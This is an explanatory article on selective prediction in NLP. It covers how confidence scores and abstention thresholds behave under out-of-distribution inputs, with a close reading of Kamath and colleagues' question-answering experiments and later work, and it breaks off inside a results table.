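# Selective prediction in natural language processing on out-of-distribution inputs, and whether abstention thresholds carry over

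## How selective prediction works and what changes when inputs shift

In selective prediction, a machine-learning system answers some inputs and declines others. For each input, the system produces an answer and a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system gives its answer. Otherwise it abstains, and the input goes to a person or to a slower, more expensive model. Medicine, law and finance are the usual examples of fields that would want this, since a wrong answer there is worse than no answer. In natural language processing (NLP), the answer can be a label for a sentence, a span of words copied from a passage, or free text from a large language model.

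Selective prediction dates back to Chow (1957), who treated the machine reading of printed characters as a statistical decision with separate weights for an error, a rejection and a correct reading. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers both assumed that the relevant probabilities were known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied systems that must learn from a finite sample, and defined coverage, risk and the trade-off between them in the form still used today. They assumed that the training sample and later inputs come from the same distribution. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, were to their knowledge the first to study selective prediction in NLP without that assumption.

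### Coverage, selective risk and the curve

Write $f(x)$ for the predictor's answer to an input $x$, $s(x)$ for the confidence score and $\tau$ for the threshold. The system outputs $f(x)$ when $s(x) \ge \tau$ and abstains otherwise. Suppose that inputs $x$ and their right answers $y$ come from a distribution $P$. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those:

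$$\phi_P(\tau) = \Pr_P[\,s(x) \ge \tau\,], \qquad R_P(\tau) = \Pr_P[\,f(x) \ne y \mid s(x) \ge \tau\,].$$

On a labelled test set, coverage and selective risk can both be calculated by counting. If a system answers 600 of 1,000 questions and 60 of those answers are wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 10%.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually, but not always, lowers risk. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) shows that the risk of EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate image classifier, stays above 5% at every threshold. At low coverage, its risk rises as the threshold increases, because some of its most confident answers are wrong.

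The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies. An operator has to pick one point on it, and *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to do so. The operator can fix a target risk and look for the largest coverage that meets it, or fix a coverage and look for the lowest risk. Either way, the operator estimates the threshold $\tau$ from a finite set of examples. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) presents a method that looks for a threshold that meets the target risk with a stated probability when new data come from the same distribution as the examples.

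Researchers who want to compare scores without choosing a point use the area under the curve, AURC. For $N$ test examples sorted from highest to lowest score,

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident answers. Lower is better. Take four answers, one of them wrong. If the wrong one has the lowest score, the four error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and AURC is 0.06. If it has the highest score they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and AURC is 0.52. Accuracy is 75% in both cases; a confident error simply counts in every term of the sum.

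An AURC can be compared with two reference points. Cattelan and Silva point out that a score that orders the answers at random has an AURC equal to the plain error rate. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use a hypothetical perfect ranking that puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one, which gives the lowest risk any score can achieve for the same predictor. If the predictor's overall accuracy is $a$, this ranking has zero risk up to coverage $a$ and a risk of $1 - a/c$ at any larger coverage $c$.

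### Where the score comes from

The cheapest score is MaxProb. The last layer of a classifier usually applies the softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs (its logits) into probabilities that sum to one, and MaxProb is the largest of them:

$$s(x) = \max_{y}\, p(y \mid x).$$

If those probabilities were exactly right, no other score would give a lower error rate at the same coverage, but they always contain some error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's single threshold is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain such errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

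Dropout switches off random parts of a network, normally only during training. With test-time dropout, the system leaves it on when answering, runs the same input $K$ times and records the probability of the chosen answer in each run. The confidence score is either the mean of those probabilities or the negative of their variance. Kamath and colleagues used 30 runs, so each answer took about 30 times as much computation as a single run.

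A calibrator is a second model that predicts whether the first model's answer is right. Developers train it on held-out labelled examples, marking each of the first model's answers right or wrong. Kamath and colleagues used a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer and the first model's five highest probabilities. A large language model can also write a confidence figure next to its answer. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) train models so that this figure ranks right answers above wrong ones.

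### Kinds of shift in text

Let $Q$ be the distribution the system is later used on. Inputs from $P$ are in-domain, and when $Q$ differs from $P$, inputs from $Q$ are out-of-distribution (OOD). Coverage and risk are averages over a distribution, so both can change when $Q$ replaces $P$, even if the predictor, score and threshold stay the same.

The most familiar case is a change of domain. For example, a system trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, might then receive questions about news stories, or trivia questions paired with web snippets. A change in label frequency is harder to notice because each input may look ordinary. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks in IID, OOD, and Adversarial Settings*, trained a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.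 On one of their datasets, the model was right 94% of the time when it predicted "entailment", 91% when it predicted "contradiction" and only 76% when it predicted "neutral". A batch with more neutral pairs than usual would probably contain more errors, even if the sentences were familiar.

Inputs from new classes are a harder case, because any label the classifier gives them is wrong and abstaining is the only good outcome. In *The Art of Abstention*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021) built test sets in which some examples fit neither of the two ordinary labels. Finally, adversarial inputs are examples that someone has written or selected so that the shortcuts models learn will fail. Varshney and colleagues include HANS in their tests, a dataset designed to expose models that judge by surface syntax.

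Theoretical work often assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the chance of being right on any given input does not. The chance of being right at a given score can still change, because many different inputs share a score and the new mix may contain a larger share of the harder ones.

### Ranking failure and threshold failure

When inputs shift, the confidence score may stop ranking right answers above wrong ones, or the ranking may still be good but the threshold too high or too low.

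A system gives every answer a score of either 0.95 (high) or 0.65 (low), and its operator sets the threshold at 0.8. On 1,000 in-domain questions, 500 answers score high and 95% of them are right; the other 500 score low and 65% are right. On 1,000 shifted questions, 600 answers score high and 60% are right; 400 score low and 30% are right. With the threshold left alone, the results are these (for AURC, tied answers come in random order, a convention that *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, also follows):

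| Data | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate with no abstention | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 50% | 5% | 20% | 0.096 |
| Shifted | 60% | 40% | 52% | 0.428 |
| Both pooled | 55% | 24% | 36% | 0.273 |

Selective risk rises from 5% to 40%. This is a threshold failure, because on each dataset high-scoring answers are still right more often than low-scoring ones, and both AURC values are well below the error rates that a random order would give. Coverage also rises, which means the system abstains less on the data it handles worse. An operator who monitors only the abstention rate would therefore see nothing alarming.

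AURC cannot detect the problem because it is calculated across all possible thresholds rather than at the operator's. If every score on the shifted data were halved, the order would stay the same and the AURC would still be 0.428, but the highest score would be 0.475, below the operator's threshold, and the system would answer nothing. Besides ranking, AURC depends on the predictor's accuracy, which accounts for much of the difference between the first two rows. Cattelan and Silva note that an AURC of 0.05 may mean perfect ranking for one classifier and random ranking for another with a 5% error rate. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, does not depend on accuracy.

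Moving the threshold would not bring the error rate near 5% here, because even the better of the two shifted groups is wrong 40% of the time. With finer-grained scores, moving the threshold can help more, but the system answers fewer inputs. Cattelan and Silva tested a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, that was right on 80.8% of ordinary test images. On a fresh sample that other researchers had collected in the same way, accuracy fell to 69.8%, and with MaxProb the classifier could get back to 80.8% only by cutting coverage to 76% of the images. Under the second of five levels of artificial corruption, coverage had to fall to 52%. These coverages assume an oracle threshold, chosen with labels from the shifted test set that a deployed system would not have.

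Pooling the two datasets produces the other failure. Low-scoring in-domain answers are right 65% of the time, but high-scoring shifted answers are right only 60% of the time, so the score ranks the less accurate group higher. At the operator's threshold, the system answers 1,100 of the 2,000 questions and gets 265 wrong. Ranking all the in-domain answers first would reduce the errors to about 240 at the same coverage. The loss is modest at this threshold, but no new threshold can recover it because changing the threshold does not change the ranking.

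This also happens with real models. Kamath and colleagues found that when their question-answering model had a MaxProb of 0.6, it was about 80% likely to be right on an in-domain question and about 45% likely on an OOD one. The pooled row represents a deployed system that receives both kinds of question.

Shift can also worsen the ranking within the shifted data alone. In image experiments, Rabanser and Papernot found that results fell further short of a perfect ranking as the shift grew stronger. Cattelan and Silva saw a similar decline but attribute it to lost accuracy, because less accurate classifiers rank their own errors worse even without shift. On that account, shift does not break the score itself, but the operator still gets a worse ranking.

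### What calibration adds

A score is calibrated if it can stand as a probability, that is, if

$$\Pr[\,f(x) = y \mid s(x) = t\,] = t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Miscalibration is usually measured by expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. In the invented example, the scores are perfectly calibrated in-domain, so answers scored 0.95 are correct 95% of the time and those scored 0.65 are correct 65% of the time. On the shifted data, both scores are 35 points too high, and ECE rises from 0 to 0.35.

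Calibration bears directly on the threshold. If a score stayed calibrated on the new data, every answer above 0.8 would have at least an 80% chance of being right, and the selective risk could not exceed 20%. It does much less for ranking. A system that gave every in-domain answer a score of 0.80 would be perfectly calibrated, since 80% of its answers are right, and useless for choosing among them. The halved scores above are the opposite case, badly calibrated with the order intact. Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction. (The calibrator, despite its name, is a source of scores; nothing ensures that its output is calibrated on new data.)

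Recalibration that applies a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change the risk-coverage curve either. Xin and colleagues put temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, in this class. Rabanser and Papernot correct them slightly, noting that dividing all the logits by a constant keeps the order of the logits but can reorder the softmax probabilities across inputs, with small gains in some experiments.

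Adjusting the scores from the two sources differently would help with the pooled data. Subtracting 0.35 from only the shifted scores lowers the shifted high group to 0.60, which correctly ranks it just below the in-domain low group at 0.65. The old threshold of 0.8 then rejects all the shifted questions, and selective risk returns to 5%. But the operator has to know which inputs are shifted and how much the score overstates their chances of being answered correctly.

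### Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and questions without answers

OOD detection, the task of telling whether an input comes from the training distribution, is a separate problem from selective prediction and has its own methods. In the invented example, a system that abstained only on the inputs flagged by a perfect detector would discard 480 correct answers on the shifted data and let through 200 wrong ones in-domain. In practice, the SQuAD-trained model of Kamath and colleagues still answered between 40% and 48% of questions correctly on four of their five OOD datasets, and 18% on the fifth, so abstaining on every OOD question would discard those correct answers. A detector is more useful for supplying the information that the adjustment above requires.

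Selective prediction differs from recognising unanswerable questions. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions whose passage contains no answer, while selective prediction concerns questions that have an answer but that the model is likely to get wrong. Kamath and colleagues tested whether methods for one task work for the other. When they treated low confidence as a prediction of "unanswerable", using the threshold that worked best, the calibrator scored 54.0% and MaxProb 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the most common response. Training the model on unanswerable questions also barely improved selective prediction, lowering the calibrator's area under the risk-coverage curve from 18.47 to 18.38 percentage points. They attribute these results to the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 looking almost exactly like answerable ones, whereas shifted questions look different and often have answers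 the model can find.

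## An experiment that trains on some out-of-distribution data

Kamath and colleagues asked what a developer can do without being told which inputs are shifted. In their experiment, the developer has only a small set of labelled questions from outside the training domain, and users' questions may well come from yet another domain. The researchers found that this set helps a calibrator decide when to abstain. However, most of the improvement they report over MaxProb comes from using a calibrator at all, which requires no OOD data.

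### Three distributions and six datasets

The question-answering (QA) model learns from a source distribution, $p_{\text{source}}$. The developer also holds a small labelled sample from a known OOD distribution, $q_{\text{known}}$. Test questions come partly from the source and partly from an unknown OOD distribution, $q_{\text{unk}}$, of which the developer has seen nothing:

$$p_{\text{test}} = \alpha\, p_{\text{source}} + (1-\alpha)\, q_{\text{unk}}.$$

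In the main experiments $\alpha = 1/2$.

Kamath's (2020) master's thesis, *Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering*, reports the same experiments at greater length. It sorts research on domain shift by whether training includes OOD examples and whether the test set is entirely OOD or a mixture of in-domain and OOD examples. Few-shot learning, for instance, trains on a handful of examples from the new domain and tests only on that domain. In the thesis, the training and test data are both mixtures, and the OOD examples in training can come from a different domain than those in the test set.

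In all six datasets, each question comes with a passage, and the answer is a span of words in that passage. The passages and questions come from quite different sources. The lengths below are in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the last column gives the accuracy of the SQuAD-trained model when it answers every question.

| Dataset | Passages | Questions | Average passage length | Accuracy |
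|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (source) | Wikipedia | Crowdworkers who had the passage | 137 | 81.0% |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia, with lists and tables | Google searches | 153 | 42.8% |
| HotpotQA | Two linked Wikipedia paragraphs | Crowdworkers writing questions that take several steps of reasoning | 232 | 44.9% |
| NewsQA | CNN articles | Crowdworkers who saw only headline and summary | 599 | 40.5% |
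| SearchQA | Web snippets | Clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 749 | 18.0% |
| TriviaQA | Web snippets | Trivia and quiz-league websites | 784 | 48.4% |

SQuAD is always the source dataset. Each of the other five datasets serves as the known OOD dataset and is paired with each of the remaining four as the unknown one, for a total of 20 pairings. Unless noted otherwise, results are averaged over these 20. Every test set contains 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 questions from the unknown dataset. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches an accepted answer.

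Kamath and colleagues trained the QA model, the pretrained language model BERT-base, on SQuAD for two passes through the data. They trained the calibrator, the random forest with seven features described earlier, on 1,600 SQuAD questions that the QA model had not trained on and 1,600 known OOD questions, with another 400 of each for tuning its settings. To measure what the OOD data contributes, they also trained a calibrator on SQuAD alone, keeping the totals at 3,200 questions for training and 800 for tuning. They also tried adding all 2,000 known OOD examples to the QA model's own training data and then relying on MaxProb instead of a calibrator.

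### What the known OOD data added

The table gives the share of test questions that each method can answer while keeping 80% or 90% of its answers correct. AURC is in percentage points, and "runs" is the number of times the QA model processes each question.

| Confidence score | Use of known OOD data | Runs | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | None | 1 | 48.2% | 21.1% | 20.54 |
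| MaxProb | QA training | 1 | 51.8% | 22.8% | 19.61 |
| Calibrator | None | 1 | 53.7% | 26.7% | 19.27 |
| Calibrator | Calibrator training | 1 | 56.1% | 29.4% | 18.47 |
| Dropout mean | None | 30 | 57.5% | 29.6% | 18.35 |
| Dropout mean | QA training | 30 | 59.6% | 30.4% | 17.72 |
| Calibrator with dropout features | None | 30 | 58.4% | 34.3% | 17.84 |
| Calibrator with dropout features | Calibrator training | 30 | 60.0% | 35.0% | 17.31 |
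| Best possible ranking of the SQuAD-trained model's answers | None | – | 74.9% | 66.6% | 9.64 |

Without dropout, known OOD data help more when used to train the calibrator than when used to retrain the QA model. Coverage at 80% accuracy is 56.1% with the calibrator and 51.8% with retraining, and the calibrator stayed ahead at every amount of known OOD data the team tried. Retraining on 2,000 examples mostly improves the model on the dataset they came from. With 2,000 SearchQA questions, for example, accuracy rises from 18% to 60% on SearchQA but hardly changes on HotpotQA and NewsQA. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the extra data do not significantly help the model on other datasets. This slightly understates their results, since accuracy on Natural Questions rose by four or five points whichever other dataset they added.

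A similar result holds for in-domain data in visual question answering, where a system answers questions about images. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022), the researchers got more coverage at low risk by using held-out data to train a second model that scores answers than by adding the data to the QA model's training, even though adding it made the QA model more accurate.

The source-only calibrator reaches 53.7%, so 5.4 of the 7.8 points that the full calibrator gains over MaxProb require no OOD data. The known OOD data account for the other 2.4 points, or about 190 of the 8,000 test questions. The source-only calibrator also supplies 67% of the gain in coverage at 90% accuracy and 61% of the gain in AURC.

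The benefit of training on known OOD data shrinks further when dropout is available. The mean over 30 dropout runs, with no calibrator and no OOD data, gives 57.5% coverage, slightly above the calibrator that learned from known OOD data. A developer could therefore get about the same improvement by running the model 30 times per answer instead of collecting labels. This requires access to the model's internals, which a service that returns only answers and probabilities does not provide. The other dropout score, the variance across runs, gives only 24.5% coverage. Once the calibrator has dropout features, known OOD data add 1.6 points of coverage at 80% accuracy and 0.7 at 90%.

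The team also trained an outlier detector, which used the same random forest, features and mixed data as the calibrator but learned to predict whether a question came from SQuAD. Using its output as a confidence score gave 37.9% coverage at 80% accuracy, ten points below MaxProb.

### Where the extra answers come from

MaxProb tends to be lower on OOD questions, but not low enough to reflect the model's lower accuracy on them. At a score of 0.6, the model is 80% accurate on in-distribution questions but only 45% accurate on OOD questions. The calibrator narrows this gap, even though it was not trained on the unknown dataset.

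The narrower gap lets the system answer more questions, nearly all of them from SQuAD. At 80% overall accuracy, SQuAD questions make up 62% of those the system answers with MaxProb and 68% with the calibrator. Multiplying these shares by total coverage gives roughly 2,380 SQuAD questions and 1,480 OOD questions with MaxProb, compared with 3,030 and 1,450 with the calibrator. The calibrator ranks doubtful OOD answers lower, so the system can include SQuAD answers that MaxProb had ranked too low and still reach 80% accuracy.

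The 80% is also an average over two groups of questions with very different accuracy. With the calibrator, 89% of the answers to SQuAD questions are right, but only 60% of the answers to OOD questions are. With MaxProb, the figures are 92% and 58%. Under either method, someone who asks only OOD questions gets a wrong answer about 40% of the time the system responds, although overall accuracy meets the 80% target. Even at 90% overall accuracy, only 72% of the calibrator's OOD answers are right.

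Part of the measured gap between the domains comes from how answers are scored. SQuAD's test questions often list several acceptable answers, while its training questions list only one, which makes the model look underconfident in-domain. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer per question, MaxProb was well calibrated on SQuAD, which implies an accuracy near 60% at a score of 0.6, rather than 80%. MaxProb was still overconfident on OOD data, so a gap remains, but at that score it would be much smaller than 35 points.

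The team also examined individual errors. They tested a calibrator trained with NewsQA on TriviaQA and sampled 100 of its most confident mistakes. In 62, the model's answer was acceptable, but the dataset listed a different wording or a slightly different span. With HotpotQA as the unknown dataset, the figure was 34 of 100. Because these samples include only the most confident mistakes, they can't be used to correct the totals. They do also suggest that exact matching overstates selective risk, especially where the system is most confident.

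The system also made the opposite error, abstaining when its answer was right, but these abstentions were often reasonable. On HotpotQA, 65 of 100 such answers were the only plausible span in the passage, so the model may well have guessed them without the reasoning the question required. On TriviaQA, a quarter of such answers had passages without enough evidence to support them. Another 45% required linking references far apart in the text, sometimes back to the article's title. Neither SQuAD nor NewsQA would have prepared the system for this.

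### What the gain depends on

The calibrator beat MaxProb in all 20 pairings, and by a wider margin when the known and unknown datasets were similar. The gains were largest between TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets. Training on NewsQA, the only other dataset that does not use Wikipedia, also helped with both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to its unusual questions, which require several steps of reasoning.

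Passage length could also explain the result, and their experiments do not rule this out. The three datasets that help one another have passages of about 600 to 800 tokens, while those in SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA average between 137 and 232. Passage length is one of the calibrator's seven features, and removing it lowers coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%, the largest drop from any single feature the team removed. Longer passages contain more candidate answers, so length is a legitimate sign of difficulty, but it also makes a news article easy to tell from a SQuAD paragraph. If the calibrator uses length to distinguish datasets, its gains would shrink on unfamiliar domains with short passages, such as HotpotQA.

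Two features that the team left out show how a signal's relation to correctness can change under shift. The thesis reports that adding question length lowered coverage at 80% accuracy to 55.9%, and that also adding word overlap between question and passage lowered it to 55.5%. Kamath suggests that long questions are easier in SQuAD because they give the model more words to match against the passage, while a long question in HotpotQA may join two conditions that the model cannot handle together. A calibrator that learned the SQuAD pattern would then assign too much confidence to wrong answers to long HotpotQA questions.

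The gain also depends on having a mixed test set. When the team varied $\alpha$ from all SQuAD to all OOD, the difference in AURC between the calibrator and MaxProb was close to zero at both ends and largest in between. This fits the breakdown by domain. The calibrator mostly improves how familiar answers rank relative to unfamiliar ones, so it has little to improve when the test set contains only one kind.

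The calibrator's advantage over retraining reverses when the developer has examples from the test distribution. With samples from $q_{\text{unk}}$ in place of $q_{\text{known}}$, retraining the QA model and using MaxProb gives an AURC of 16.35, and training a calibrator gives 17.87. Compared with the main results, having the right domain improves retraining by 3.3 points and the calibrator by only 0.6. Much of the difference presumably comes from accuracy, since higher accuracy also lowers AURC. Training on 2,000 examples from the right dataset raised the model's accuracy on it by between 2 points (TriviaQA) and 42 (SearchQA). A developer who can label a couple of thousand real user questions should therefore probably retrain first. The calibrator makes more sense when the future domain is unknown, because its benefit depends less on guessing the domain correctly.

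### What the developer has to know

The experiment requires marking the model's answers right or wrong on 2,000 OOD questions. This is free for researchers because benchmark datasets come with answers. A hospital or law firm would have to pay experts to do it, and a gain of 2.4 points of coverage may not justify the expense. Kamath wanted to remove the need for labelling, and proposed looking inside BERT for signs that the model could handle a new input, which might let developers estimate OOD error without labelled OOD data.

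The developer must also have some idea of which domains matter. All six datasets contain English questions whose answers are spans of a passage, and Kamath and colleagues took them from one shared competition that had put them in a common format. The unknown domains in this experiment are therefore fairly similar to the known one. Real users may paste in contracts or misspelt complaints, or write in another language. Researchers who certify thresholds with proxy shifts similarly rely on anticipating the shifts that users will bring.

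Even when developers know which dataset future inputs will come from, the examples they train on may not match those inputs. The SQuAD-trained model gets 60.0% of HotpotQA's training questions right but only 44.8% of its validation questions, because the validation set contains only questions that HotpotQA's creators classed as hard. The team removed the easier training questions to avoid this mismatch. This was possible because HotpotQA's questions come with difficulty labels, which questions from users lack.

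Using several known domains may be safer than using one. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and Greenfeld (2021) trained or adjusted classifiers to be calibrated on several domains at once and found that these classifiers performed better on held-out domains. They also prove that, under certain conditions, such a classifier cannot rely on spurious correlations, meaning patterns that hold in some domains and fail in others. The length of a SQuAD question looks like such a pattern. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) also prepares for shift in advance, by training the component that decides when to abstain while leaving the predictor fixed, though the goal is to make the accepted answers better calibrated.

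The experiment also assumes that the calibration and test data have the same mixing ratio. Both are half SQuAD and half OOD, and when the team varied the ratio, they changed it in both together, so they never tested a mismatch. A mismatch could matter because the right confidence for an ambiguous answer depends on the mix, and few operators know what share of future questions will be unfamiliar. Of the answers with a MaxProb of 0.6, about 62% are right if half come from SQuAD, about 76% if nine in ten do, and about 48% if one in ten does. If the other features don't indicate where these answers come from, a calibrator trained on an even mix would give them the wrong confidence in the latter two cases. It could also misrank them relative to answers whose origin is clear.

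The headline coverage of 56.1% is the largest share of questions the system can answer at any threshold while getting 80% of its answers right. It therefore assumes an oracle threshold, as does every other coverage figure in the results table. This is a fair way to compare scores, since every method gets the same help, but it does not show what accuracy an operator would get by choosing a threshold on the calibration data and applying it to the unknown domain. That accuracy could be 80% or well below it. The calibrator's probabilities are closer to the true frequencies on OOD data than MaxProb's are, which is some reason to expect its threshold to carry over better, but Kamath and colleagues did not test this.

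Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, criticise earlier NLP work for tending to assume access to OOD data and to leave open whether thresholds generalise. *SIEVES* (2026), which evaluates selective prediction on five OOD visual question-answering benchmarks, still reports coverage at fixed levels of risk, from 1% to 30%.

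An experiment can also fix the threshold in advance and measure the accuracy that results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained a probe (a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations) on simple factual statements, then used it to accept or reject the model's answers to questions, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. In one test the probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were right. The threshold wasn't chosen to meet a target error rate, and the result would not satisfy an operator who needed 80% accuracy. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) starts from a target error rate for the accepted answers. Its method estimates the error rate at each threshold on a calibration set, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the most permissive threshold that still meets the target. This margin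 does not cover the error that arises when the calibration set comes from the wrong domain.

### Later tests of the design

In *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) used the same setup with different features. They trained calibrators on SQuAD plus either HotpotQA or Natural Questions, and tested them on the other four datasets, with no SQuAD questions in the test. When HotpotQA was the known dataset, the features of Kamath and colleagues, including dropout statistics, raised coverage at 80% accuracy from 38.3% with MaxProb to 39.7%. When it was Natural Questions, coverage rose from 45.9% to 51.5%. The two test sets differ slightly, so these gains are not strictly comparable, but the difference between them agrees with the earlier finding that HotpotQA has little in common with the other datasets.

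Zhang and colleagues then added the QA model's internal representation of the question and passage, along with its representation of a paraphrased passage, made by translating the text into another language and back. Coverage rose to 43.9% and 57.6%. Each of these calibrators had trained on two datasets, so the comparison shows the value of better features but doesn't show what the known OOD data contributed. The better features alone added four to six points, more than the 2.4 points that known OOD data added in the original experiment.

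In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) made the calibrator's task easier by training it on 500 labelled examples from the test domain. They measured the area under a curve of answer quality against coverage, so higher is better. On TriviaQA, the original features scored about the same as MaxProb (76.6 against 76.7), and on HotpotQA they added about one point. Each of these test sets contains a single kind of question, a setting in which the original experiment also found almost no gain. But on adversarial SQuAD, where each passage has a misleading sentence added at the end, the original features raised the score from 70.9 to 76.8.

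Ye and Durrett's own calibrator adds features from LIME, a technique that estimates how much each word influenced a prediction by hiding random sets of words and recording how the prediction changes. For example, an answer is more trustworthy when the proper nouns in the question strongly influenced it. With these features, the scores rose to 78.7 on TriviaQA, 78.2 on HotpotQA and 83.9 on the adversarial questions. In some settings this calibrator outperformed retraining the model on target data, so the reversal that Kamath and colleagues reported is not a general rule. Ye and Durrett also found that a calibrator trained on one new domain sometimes worked on another.

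*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of looking inside the model to large language models. It trains a linear probe on a model's activations, recorded after the model has read a question but before it starts to answer, to predict whether the answer will be right. Probes trained on general trivia questions also worked on a range of other knowledge datasets, and did better than the model's stated confidence. The tests covered three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. This is close to what Kamath hoped for in the thesis, since the probe needs no labels from the new datasets, but carrying over between sets of factual questions does not show that a probe would work on a very different task.

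*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) suggests an easier way to get labels. Researchers trained one language model on records of right and wrong answers from many others, and it predicted the correctness of those models' answers as well as it predicted the correctness of its own. It also improved selective prediction. If these results hold under domain shift, a developer could train a calibrator partly on other systems' past answers.

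Dancette and colleagues ran the most direct test of the known OOD design outside text, and the results were unfavorable to the design. Their in-domain data was VQA v2, a standard set of questions about photographs. Their unknown OOD data was AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to make models fail. For known OOD data they used OK-VQA, which has similar images but questions that require outside knowledge, and VizWiz, which consists of photographs and questions from people with visual impairments. Their version of a calibrator, which they call a selector, is a small neural network that takes the QA model's internal representations as input.

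On a test set with equal parts VQA v2 and AdVQA, MaxProb could answer 5.8% of the questions at 5% risk. A selector trained only on in-domain data raised this coverage to 16.0%. Adding the known OOD data lowered coverage to 14.9% and barely changed AURC (from 18.97 to 19.08). With AdVQA at a tenth of the test set, coverage at 5% risk was 41.6% without known OOD data and 41.1% with it. Dancette and colleagues then tried OK-VQA alone as the known OOD data, because it is closer to AdVQA than VizWiz is. AURC improved slightly on both mixtures, but coverage at 1% risk fell.

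Dancette and colleagues suggest that the older approach may not generalise well to tasks that combine images and text. The amount of in-domain data could also explain the result. Their selector had 86,000 in-domain examples, against 3,200 for the source-only calibrator in the text experiment, and may already have learned most of what it could have learned from extra data. The known OOD data was also an odd match for the target questions, because only the target questions were written to defeat a model. The in-domain selector accounted for all of the improvement over MaxProb at 5% risk, whereas the source-only calibrator of Kamath and colleagues accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in their experiment at 20% risk. Dancette and colleagues used only in-domain training data for their main experiments, as Varshney and colleagues had done in a comparison across 17 text datasets.

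## Experiments that use only in-domain data

A developer without OOD data can still replace MaxProb with another score, which usually requires extra computation or some held-out in-domain examples. Varshney and colleagues tested five such replacements and concluded that none beats MaxProb both consistently and by much. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator beat MaxProb in all 20 of their pairings. These findings seem to conflict, probably mostly because the two teams used different kinds of test set.

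### A comparison across three tasks

The 17 datasets in the comparison cover three tasks. For language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Varshney and colleagues trained BERT-base on SNLI, MNLI or DNLI and treated the other two as OOD. For duplicate detection, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, they trained on QQP or MRPC. For question answering, they trained on SQuAD and tested on the five other datasets from the 2020 study. The adversarial sets included HANS for inference and, for duplicate detection, two versions of PAWS, whose sentence pairs were made by scrambling words.

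Two of the five methods, test-time dropout and label smoothing, need no held-out data. Test-time dropout uses 10 or 30 runs. Label smoothing trains the model with a target probability slightly below 1 for the right answer, which discourages overconfidence, and then uses the model's MaxProb as the score.

The other three are calibrators. The first is a random forest that predicts right or wrong, much like the one from 2020. The second is a random forest that predicts a number. If $m$ is the MaxProb of an answer, its training target is

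$$t = \begin{cases} 0.5 + m/2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.5 - m/2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A wrong answer therefore has a target of 0.05 if its MaxProb is 0.9, and 0.25 if its MaxProb is 0.5. The third calibrator is another BERT-base, which takes the text as input instead of a few features. All three learned only from held-out in-domain examples.

The table shows how much each method lowered AURC compared with MaxProb, in percentage points, averaged over the training sets for each task. A negative number means the method did worse than MaxProb.

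| Task and test data | MaxProb AURC | Dropout, 10 runs | Dropout, 30 runs | Label smoothing | Calibrator (right or wrong) | Calibrator (number) | Calibrator (reads text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, in-domain | 5.20 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.27 | −3.46 |
| Inference, OOD | 31.14 | −0.20 | −0.08 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 0.79 | −7.01 |
| Inference, adversarial | 37.55 | −0.87 | −0.75 | −0.43 | −0.95 | −1.27 | −7.32 |
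| Duplicates, in-domain | 4.07 | 0.40 | 0.49 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.23 | −4.72 |
| Duplicates, OOD | 36.09 | 5.06 | 5.18 | 2.61 | 0.64 | 1.83 | −2.91 |
| Duplicates, adversarial | 62.39 | −1.76 | −1.68 | −1.07 | −0.72 | −0.52 | 0.16 |
| Questions, in-domain | 6.71 | 0.65 | 0.71 | – | 0.56 | 0.46 | −8.01 |
| Questions, OOD | 46.73 | 2.17 | 2.38 | – | 0.80 | 0.79 | −13.58 |
| Questions, adversarial | 33.69 | 0.35 | 0.64 | – | 0.42 | 0.51 | −14.18 |

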